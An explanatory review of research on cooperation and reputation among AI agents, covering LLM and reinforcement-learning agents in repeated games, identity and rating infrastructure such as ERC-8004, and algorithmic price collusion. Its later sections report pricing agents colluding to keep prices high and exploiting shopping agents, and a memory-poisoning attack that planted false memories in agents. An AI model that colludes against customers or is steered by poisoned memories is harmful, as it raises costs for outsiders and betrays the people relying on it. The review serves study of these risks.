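Unlike a bare report of the action, a written message can include a donor's reason for refusing to help. This also matters for the theory behind the experiment, in which Zhu and colleagues argue that gossip can sustain cooperation if δ is at least c/b. Their proof uses a strategy in which donors refuse to help anyone ever reported for defecting, and recipients report every refusal. If δ is above c/b, donors would then rather help known cheats than damage their own reputations, as under image scoring, so their threat to refuse is not credible. The threshold still holds under a norm that excuses justified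 refusals.

The agents coped fairly well with cheats. As reports accumulated about a player who always defected, the agents helped it less and less. When two players constantly defected, praised each other and spread false criticism of the rest, most models still earned more than those two. The agents could compare public messages with their own experience and discount those that didn't match.

An earlier experiment gave less consistent results. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes tested the 2024 models Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o. Donors learned how the recipient had treated others and chose how much of their resources to give. The recipient received twice that amount. The most successful agents in each generation survived, and new agents could draw on their strategies. Over the generations, groups of Claude agents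 became far more cooperative than groups using the other models, but results differed considerably even between runs with the same model.

Zhu and colleagues object that this game had a fixed length, so cooperation was not an equilibrium. Tewolde and colleagues add that each model played only against copies of itself. The experiment therefore shows that habits of giving can spread among agents of the same kind, but it does not show that self-interested agents with different strategies would adopt them.

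### Does reasoning make models less cooperative?

Two studies from 2025 suggested that reasoning makes language models less cooperative. David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues reported that reasoning models became free-riders in public goods games, and Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado found that reasoning made models less generous.

Zhu and colleagues argue that reasoning models respond more strongly to incentives than chat models do. When the game had a known last round, so that cooperation was not an equilibrium, their reasoning models mostly defected even with gossip, while some chat models kept helping. When gossip made helping worthwhile, average cooperation rates were similar, at 85% for reasoning models and 87% for chat models.

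The comparison between groups is imperfect because the models differ in many other ways. The study also classes Kimi-K2-Instruct as a reasoning model, although it normally answers without extended thinking. Comparing the same model with and without reasoning is more informative. DeepSeek-V3.1 never cooperated without gossip in either mode, and with gossip it cooperated 94% of the time with thinking off and 100% with it on. The two versions of Gemini 3 Flash both defected in single rounds and earned similar payoffs under repetition.

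Reasoning may therefore have made a larger difference in older models. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that even models that answer immediately now defect in single rounds because developers train them on text from reasoning models.

### Prompts, familiar games and worthless points

Small changes to the instructions can change how a model plays. In a 2025 paper that tested models from 2023 and earlier, Elif Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 never cooperated again in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma after its partner defected once. It became more forgiving when they told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes. Other early models were more forgiving than people in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, so GPT-4's harshness was not typical of language models.

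Zhu and colleagues gave their agents considerable help. They described the agents as self-interested, far-sighted and rational, reminded each donor that the recipient's message would remain visible to all future partners, and asked agents to consider whether deviating would improve their total payoff. Explicitly telling agents how to find an equilibrium made little further difference to most models, but agents might cooperate less if they had to notice for themselves that others were watching.

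Models may also have learned about the games from their training data. Tewolde and colleagues avoided the games' names and labeled the moves neutrally, yet in an example they published, Gemini 3 Flash immediately called the game "a classic Prisoner's Dilemma". The models did best in this game, perhaps because it is simple or because their training data included so much about it. A model that has learned that tit-for-tat is a good strategy can play it without calculating whether future cooperation is worth more than the gain from cheating. The poor results in the traveler's dilemma suggest that this learning does not always carry over to less familiar games.

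The games were also short. Zhu and colleagues told agents that play would continue indefinitely, but judging by the reported scores, each agent was the donor only four times. Tewolde and colleagues used 15 rounds in their main experiments. A short game doesn't necessarily distort incentives if the agents don't know when it will end, but it can't show whether reputations survive hundreds of interactions, during which mistaken reports and disagreements could accumulate.

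Finally, the points in these experiments have no value to a language model beyond what its instructions give them. A human subject who cheats takes home more money, while a model that cheats has only followed its instructions more or less successfully. The experiments therefore test whether a model can recognise when cooperation serves an assigned goal. They provide less evidence about how an agent behaves when its user gives it a task without mentioning payoffs or reputation.

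### Agents that learn from their payoffs

Reinforcement learning trains programs by making actions that earned more in the past more likely. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) worked out when such learners will keep cooperating once they have started. A pattern of behavior is stable if each action it prescribes earns strictly more than any alternative, with future payoffs discounted.

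When two learners play the donation game repeatedly and remember only the previous round, grim trigger can be stable if δ is above c/b, the same threshold as in equilibrium theory. Another strategy, win-stay, lose-shift, cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round and defects otherwise. It punishes a defection with only one round of mutual defection, so it needs δ above c/(b − c) to be stable. With b = 3 and c = 1, the thresholds are 1/3 for grim trigger and 1/2 for win-stay, lose-shift. In the running example, win-stay, lose-shift would need δ above 1, which is impossible.

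When win-stay, lose-shift and grim trigger are both possible, the learners tend to settle on win-stay, lose-shift, because it restores cooperation after the random moves they occasionally try and grim trigger does not. Tit-for-tat is never stable, because a learner facing it does best to cooperate unconditionally if δ is above c/b and to defect unconditionally otherwise.

Geng and colleagues obtained similar thresholds for reputation. If learners know a recipient's reputation with probability q and treat unknown recipients as good, then under image scoring, helping good recipients is stable when δq exceeds c/b. In the running example, δ must be above 0.625 when q is 0.8. This calculation assumes that everyone refuses to help bad recipients, so it leaves out image scoring's main weakness. With the leading eight norms, cooperation can be stable for any δ above c/b if learners almost always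 know recipients' reputations.

The learners in this model are given the norm and learn only whom to help. Constant defection is also stable, although simulated learners sometimes escaped it by chance. The threshold therefore indicates when learners can sustain cooperation but doesn't indicate how likely they are to reach it.

Learners can also appear cooperative only because they have not explored enough. In a single-round donation game, Geng and colleagues found that learners who start with optimistic enough expectations can keep cooperating most of the time, even though defecting would earn more. In the running example, this can happen if they choose at random less than about 29% of the time, but cooperation disappears if they explore more.

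*Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compared people with Q-learning programs, which estimate the long-term value of each move from experience. Economists are interested in this comparison partly because pricing programs might learn to collude. In the infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, the programs tended to cooperate less than people, particularly when cooperation was risky or could not be an equilibrium.

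### Learning the norm as well

Earlier reinforcement-learning systems usually gave agents a fixed norm, such as stern judging, or added a reward for having a good reputation. Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, designed a method called COOPER in which agents learn how to judge others and how to act on those judgments at the same time. Every agent gives every other agent a score between −1 and 1, starting at 0. In each round:

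1. The agent adjusts its scores after seeing those of its neighbors in a social network.
2. It chooses a move based on these scores, including what others seem to think of it.
3. It updates its partner's score using their last two encounters.

Neural networks carry out all three steps, and no built-in rule treats a high score as good or awards one for cooperation. If a move earns a high payoff, training adjusts both the choice of move and the scoring rules that led to it. Learning the scoring rules is difficult because a change in scoring might affect payoffs only much later. Song and colleagues shorten this delay by training the choice of move on scores that already reflect the latest encounter, although the agent chose its move before that encounter.

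They also avoid a problem with rewarding reputation directly. One earlier system multiplied an agent's payoff by a factor that rose with its reputation. This increased losses as well as gains, so an agent with a reputation score of 1 lost twice as much from helping a defector as an agent with a score of 0.

Song and colleagues tested groups of ten agents over 50 rounds. In the donation game, COOPER agents learned to cooperate at high rates in several kinds of network, while agents using a standard learning method without reputation ended up defecting. Cooperation fell noticeably when agents could not exchange scores, and it never emerged when they could not update scores from their own encounters. COOPER brought a modest improvement in a more complex game about collecting coins.

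The norms that emerged looked little like the leading eight. In fully connected networks, agents tended to defect on partners they had previously cooperated with and to cooperate with those they had defected on, which resembles taking turns more than rewarding good behavior.

Two features of the design also make it hard to tell how much reputation contributed. Partners could meet again, so some of the cooperation may have come from direct reciprocity. The training pulls each agent's scores toward the average of its neighbors' scores, although Song and colleagues say that the norms arise entirely from payoffs. This pull builds in some of the agreement that was hard to achieve in earlier models of private assessment.

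### People playing against machines

In a 2019 study by Fatimah Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, programs could get people to cooperate in repeated games, but cooperation fell sharply when people knew their partner was a machine.

Repetition can widen the gap between how often people cooperate with humans and with artificial agents. In one experiment, people cooperated equally often with both in single-round prisoner's dilemmas, but less often with artificial agents when the game was repeated. Many expected the artificial agent to cooperate and defected anyway, even when it was playing on behalf of another person. In another experiment, Americans cooperated less with artificial agents than with people, but Japanese participants treated both alike. In *Normative Equivalence in human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) studied groups of three people and one bot in a repeated public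 goods game and concluded that cooperation depended on behavior rather than identity.

An artificial agent may win more cooperation from people by being fair than by always cooperating. *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024) describes an experiment in which 1,152 participants could communicate with language models before playing. The models took on selfish, cooperative or fair personalities. Although the fair models occasionally broke their promises to cooperate, only they drew as much cooperation from people as other people did. The cooperative models may have done worse because people have nothing to lose by cheating an agent that always cooperates.

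People also seem to consider the machine's objective. Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024) had people play an infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma against learning programs that either imitated humans or maximised profit. The theoretical threshold for cooperation predicted people's choices better when they played against the profit-maximising programs.

These experiments are hard to compare because they differ in what happens to the machine's earnings. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, a review of more than 160 studies, found that researchers differed drastically in how they implemented those payoffs and what they told participants about them. Cheating the machine hurts somebody if its earnings go to another person, but if nobody receives them, a participant may defect simply because they think there is no one to cooperate with.

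## Using reputation among deployed AI agents

In most of these experiments, the players kept one identity throughout and the researchers recorded their moves correctly. Neither is certain for an agent that buys supplies for a company or sells services online. In *Dissociative Identity*, Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) list eight things that reputation requires: a lasting identity, consistent behavior, repeated dealings, memory, observable conduct, sensitivity to punishment, identities that are hard to replace, and onlookers who learn from seeing others punished. They argue that agents built on language models lack the basis for these requirements, and that people should monitor and restrict such agents instead of rating them.

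Their case is strongest if the reputation has to belong to the agent itself rather than to the person or company behind it.

### Who carries the reputation

A deployed agent consists of a language model, instructions, a memory, tools and a program that connects them. Its operator, the person or company that runs it, can replace each part separately. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) calls each running copy, with its own user, tools and history, an agent instance.

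An AI instance created for a single task has no future business to lose, so the threat of a bad record cannot deter it. Attaching the record to the model instead lets users free-ride. If 1,000 users run agents on one model and partners judge the model by its average conduct, a user who cheats suffers only about a thousandth of the resulting loss of trust. The developer has more reason to protect the model's reputation, because distrust drives customers away, but it does not control what every user tells the model to do.

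Reputation is usually better attached to the operator, which chooses the instructions, keeps the profits and outlasts any single agent. The relevant discount factor δ is then the operator's. Suppose an operator creates a new agent for each task and has a 90% chance of needing another after each one. If partners check the operator's record, it faces the same incentives in the running example as one long-lived player with δ = 0.9, so cheating gains it 1 and loses it 9. If partners see only the individual agent's record, δ is zero because that agent has no later tasks.

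Somebody who needs an agent only once has no record to protect, but a deposit can replace the threat of lost business. If half of all cheating is detected, a cheater who would forfeit a deposit of 2 has an expected loss of 1, which cancels a gain of 1.

The operator must also make the agent value future profit as much as the operator does. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) prompted language models to maximise profit over a shorter or longer horizon, and the models behaved accordingly. An operator that tells its agent only to get the best deal today may therefore lose a reputation it wanted to keep.

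### Agents that do not learn from punishment

Hu and colleagues object that punishing an agent achieves nothing. Its model does not change with use, and its operator can wipe its memory, so the agent will not remember the punishment or behave better because of it.

In a repeated game, however, threats work because players anticipate them, so a player can be deterred without first being punished. An operator who expects to lose customers over a dishonest agent has a reason to deploy an honest one. If the operator responds to complaints by replacing a bad agent with a better one, the punishment has worked. Corporate reputations work similarly, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge, because owners, managers and employees bear the consequences.

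They reply that there may be nobody to hold responsible. One agent may delegate to another until no human understands or controls the result, and some agents may go on running without an owner. According to *AI Identity* (2026), no jurisdiction yet has a liability framework for autonomous agents. An ownerless agent that pays for its own computing would still lose income if others refused to deal with it, but the loss would deter it only if its objective gave weight to that income and it could not start again under another name.

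In Friedman and Resnick's model, dues from newcomers preserve most of the gains from cooperation even when new names are free. Hu and colleagues overstate the problem when they cite the model as proof that free names make cooperation collapse.

### Updates and resets

Suppose an agent has completed 500 jobs without a complaint, and its operator then replaces its underlying model. If partners trust the agent because its operator would lose a valuable record by cheating, the replacement changes little. But if they take the record as evidence of the agent's character or skill, most of that evidence is now out of date.

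Hu and colleagues call such a replacement "config-swap laundering" when the old reputation hides a change in the agent. They propose tying the agent's identity cryptographically to its model, instructions, tools and memory, so that any change leads to a new evaluation and a new record. It is hard to decide which changes should erase the old record. An agent's memory may change after every conversation, and if each change erased the record, no agent could build a reputation. If only a new model erased it, an operator could still make an honest agent dishonest by rewriting its instructions.

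Resets also weaken direct reciprocity, because an agent that has lost its memory cannot retaliate against a partner that cheated it. But an agent that keeps its memory can have it corrupted. Hu and colleagues cite an attack that planted false memories in agents with a 98.2% success rate, using only ordinary queries. Such an attack could make an agent distrust an honest partner or trust a cheat. Records kept outside the agent avoid both problems if they are reliable.

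Software can also build a record much faster than a person can. An agent might complete thousands of tiny deals in a few hours and then cheat on a large one. The number of past deals is a poor guide to whether it will cheat, because deterrence depends on future earnings. Under the deterrence condition for a fixed pair, if a good record brings in 0.01 per deal and δ is 0.99, the record is worth 0.99 in future earnings. It can deter theft of up to that amount, whether the agent has completed ten deals or ten thousand.

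### What copies can tell about each other

If two AI agents have the same model, instructions and tools, one agent's record is good evidence about how the other will behave. A new copy that could prove its configuration would therefore not need to earn trust from nothing, as newcomers usually do.

But 100 copies that behave well do not amount to 100 independent tests. A standard formula from statistics shows how much correlation matters. If ρ is the correlation between any two observations, n of them carry as much information about an average as

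n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, 100 copies are worth about two independent observations, and no number of further copies can raise this above two. An unusual situation that makes one copy cheat may also make all the others cheat at the same moment, before anyone can react to the first offense.

The same applies when agents rate others. Suppose ten agents recommend a seller, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If they are copies that make the same errors, it is 10%. Agents with different names may also make the same errors, because most of the products in the 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey that Hu and colleagues cite, rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models.

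Copies of the same agent might sustain a norm such as stern judging more easily than independent observers could. Under such norms, disagreement among observers harms cooperation more than a moderate number of shared mistakes does, and copies that see the same events are likely to reach the same verdict. This is a conjecture from models of private assessment, and the agreement would not make the verdicts more accurate.

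### Designs for identifying and rating agents

Chan and colleagues describe infrastructure that could help partners find out whom they are dealing with. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose portable proofs of past conduct. Ethereum's *ERC-8004* is a standard for public registries of agents on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls.

| | Agent infrastructure | Virtual agent economies | ERC-8004 |
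|---|---|---|---|
| **What it records** | Agent's identifier, responsible person or company, certified properties | Signed statements, such as "successful transaction completion" | Agent's identifier and services, ratings, checks of its work |
| **Who can write** | Users, operators, auditors | Issuers such as marketplaces | Owners register agents, clients rate them, validators check work |
| **Main protection** | Verified legal identity, certificates that can expire or be withdrawn | Signatures, trusted issuers, proof that an account belongs to a unique human | Ban on rating one's own agent, filtering by reviewer |

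In Chan and colleagues' design, an identifier belongs to an instance of an agent and could link to certificates stating, for example, which tools the agent can use or how much freedom its operator has given it. The identifier could also connect an agent to the helpers it creates, so that the agent cannot escape blame by splitting a harmful task among them. An intermediary could keep the responsible person's name private and release it only after harm occurs, much as a registry links a license plate to a driver. These links show who should carry a reputation, but Chan and colleagues leave open whether there should also be a system of reviews.

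A certificate is only as reliable as its issuer. Chan and colleagues mention TRUSTe, a company that certified the privacy policies of websites but often did not check them. A 2009 study found that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without.

In the design by Tomašev and colleagues, a marketplace signs a statement about a seller, the seller stores it, and a future buyer checks the signature. The buyer must still decide whether to trust the marketplace. Sellers choose which statements to show and can leave out unfavorable ones, so the design needs a public list of withdrawn statements or some other source of negative information. An agent may have either a disposable identifier for a temporary task or a lasting one, and partners would have good reason to entrust anything valuable only to agents with lasting identifiers.

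Both papers propose designs without measuring how a working system performs. Related commercial work focuses on who authorised an agent. GLEIF (2026), the foundation behind an international system of identifiers for companies, proposes credentials that prove which organisation an agent acts for and what it may do. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Building the Agentic Economy* describes a prototype, launched with Visa, in which identity tokens let shopping agents pass login pages and checkouts. Such a token can show whom to blame if something goes wrong, but not whether the agent has behaved well before.

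### What happened when a registry opened

ERC-8004 launched on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026 and on BNB Smart Chain and Base a few days later. For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating on all three blockchains up to 13 May.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
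| Valid registration that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings without evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as possible Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings once those reviewers are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

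Most registrations were placeholders, not working agents. A separate study, which *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites, likewise found early adoption "registration-heavy but operationally shallow".

The registry's simple average is easy to manipulate because ratings can be almost any number. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and one new rating of about −155,000 would reduce that average to zero. Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would prevent this, but the median agent would still need only one more perfect score to reach an average of 90. Honest reviewers also use different scales. Under the label "review", some rated from 0 to 5 and others from 0 to 100.

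An owner cannot rate its own agent from the account that registered it, but can do so from a new account. Xiong and colleagues looked for such ratings by tracing which accounts had received their first funds from the same source. Shared funding does not prove shared control, since one platform may fund the accounts of many separate users. The true share of Sybils (multiple accounts controlled by one party) could therefore be lower than this method suggests. Even without this method, the ratings lack supporting evidence. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent the kind of payment that agents there commonly use.

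According to Ethereum's specification, averages are open to Sybil attacks unless users choose which reviewers to count, and others are expected to build systems that rate the reviewers. This approach resembles the methods that measure trust from a chosen starting point, but Xiong and colleagues report that no systems for rating reviewers exist yet. One version of the specification required an agent to authorise each client before the client could leave a rating. That would reduce spam but let agents refuse authorisation to clients who seemed likely to complain. The contracts in the study have no such requirement. The registry for independent checks of agents' work had not opened on any of the three blockchains.

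ERC-8004 identities can also be transferred. A new owner has to set a new payment address, but the ratings stay with the identity. An operator who is about to leave the market can therefore sell a good record to someone who plans to exploit it.

Xiong and colleagues recommend using medians, fixing the scale for each label, limiting the influence of reviewers funded from the same source, and requiring evidence of a real transaction, but they have not tested these changes. Proof of payment would offer limited protection, because an owner could pay their own agent from a second account and keep the money. Reviewers could instead put down a deposit that they lose if a dispute shows their rating was false, but somebody would have to judge the dispute.

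The registry has also had little money to protect so far. On Base, the median agent whose payments the researchers could identify had received $0.70. That is 259 times the cost of a rating, so manipulation looks profitable, but the study did not measure whether false ratings led anyone to lose money.

### Cooperation at the expense of outsiders

Even a reputation system that works perfectly may not benefit society, because better records and longer horizons can reduce conflict between agents but also make it easier for them to collude against others. A 2025 report on multi-agent risks by Lewis Hammond and colleagues lists collusion as one of three ways groups of AI agents can fail, along with conflict and failure to coordinate despite common goals.

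Price competition shows how. Suppose two shops sell similar products that cost them 2 per unit. Each sells 14 units, minus 2 for every 1 in its own price, plus 1 for every 1 in its rival's price. The competitive price is 6, and the price that maximises their joint profit is 8. If each shop chooses between these two prices, their profits are as follows:

| | Rival charges 8 | Rival charges 6 |
|---|---|---|
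| **Charge 8** | 36 | 24 |
| **Charge 6** | 40 | 32 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which charging 8 counts as cooperation. On the scale used here, g is 1 and ℓ is 2. Grim trigger can therefore keep the price at 8 if δ is at least 1/2, even if the shops never communicate. Customers then pay a third more and buy a quarter less.

In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that simple Q-learning programs can learn to collude on prices without being instructed to and without communicating. The programs' prices settled above the competitive level. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round, the other cut its own price in response, and both gradually returned to the high price. This response matches the temporary punishment described in repeated-game theory.

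High prices alone do not show that programs have learned to punish, since they may result from too little exploration, as in Geng and colleagues' single-round game. Small changes in how pricing programs explore have changed the results. The programs also needed hundreds of thousands of rounds of training, more than any shop could run on real customers, and a smarter rival might exploit them.

### Language models that set prices

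Language models need no such training, so Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer tested whether they would collude too, as *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) recounts. In their experiments, language models in repeated markets set prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. The wording of the prompt affected how high prices went, but they stayed above the competitive level across versions. The researchers identified fear of a price war as one contributing factor.

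Keppo and colleagues examined whether this still holds when the sellers differ, as real firms do. Most of their agents ran on DeepSeek-R1, an open-source reasoning model.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two with short horizons | About 0% |
| Two patient | 22% |
| One patient, one with a short horizon | 10% |
| Two with unequal data on past prices | 7% |
| One patient language model, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
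| Three patient | 36% |
| Four patient | 11% |
| Five patient | 3% |
| Two patient, one on a larger model than the other | 21% |

The effects of patience and data fit the folk theorem's logic. If one seller's δ is below the threshold, it gains by undercutting the other, however patient the other is. A seller that cannot see its rival's prices cannot reliably detect a price cut, so its threat to retaliate is less of a deterrent. The effect of adding a third seller is harder to explain, because additional sellers usually make collusion more difficult. Prices also took longer to settle with three sellers.

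These experiments do not establish that the models use threats as the theory describes. Keppo and colleagues measured prices, and the models' written remarks about avoiding price wars are only suggestive. The markets were also much simpler than real ones.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* notes that Delta Air Lines has announced that it uses generative AI to set some domestic fares, but that firms have not used language models for pricing long enough to produce much public data. The best field evidence is about older software. Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations and found that pricing algorithms raised margins only where all local competitors had adopted them.

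Collusion can take forms other than price-fixing and can occur between different kinds of firms. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which firms run by language models divided markets among themselves without communicating. It also cites research in which a platform and its sellers independently learned to exploit the biases of customers' shopping agents. The shopping agents are also outsiders to the collusion, even though they take part in every transaction.

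Competition law is poorly suited to this behavior. In the United States, it mainly prohibits agreements between firms, and programs that independently learn to keep prices high may never make one. In the most prominent case, the Department of Justice sued RealPage in 2024 over a different practice, its software's use of information from competing landlords to recommend rents. Keppo and colleagues see their result on data as support for the theory behind the case. But they gave competitors unequal access to data, whereas a ban on sharing would remove that access for all of them.

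Some remedies for collusion would also make honest cooperation harder. Hiding past prices makes it harder to punish a price cut, but hiding past conduct in general would also protect cheats. Mixing different pricing systems may help, although Keppo and colleagues found that a difference in model size alone did not, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. They also found that GPT-5-mini responded to an explicit instruction to avoid collusion. A firm that profits from high prices has little reason to give its agent that instruction unless the law requires it.
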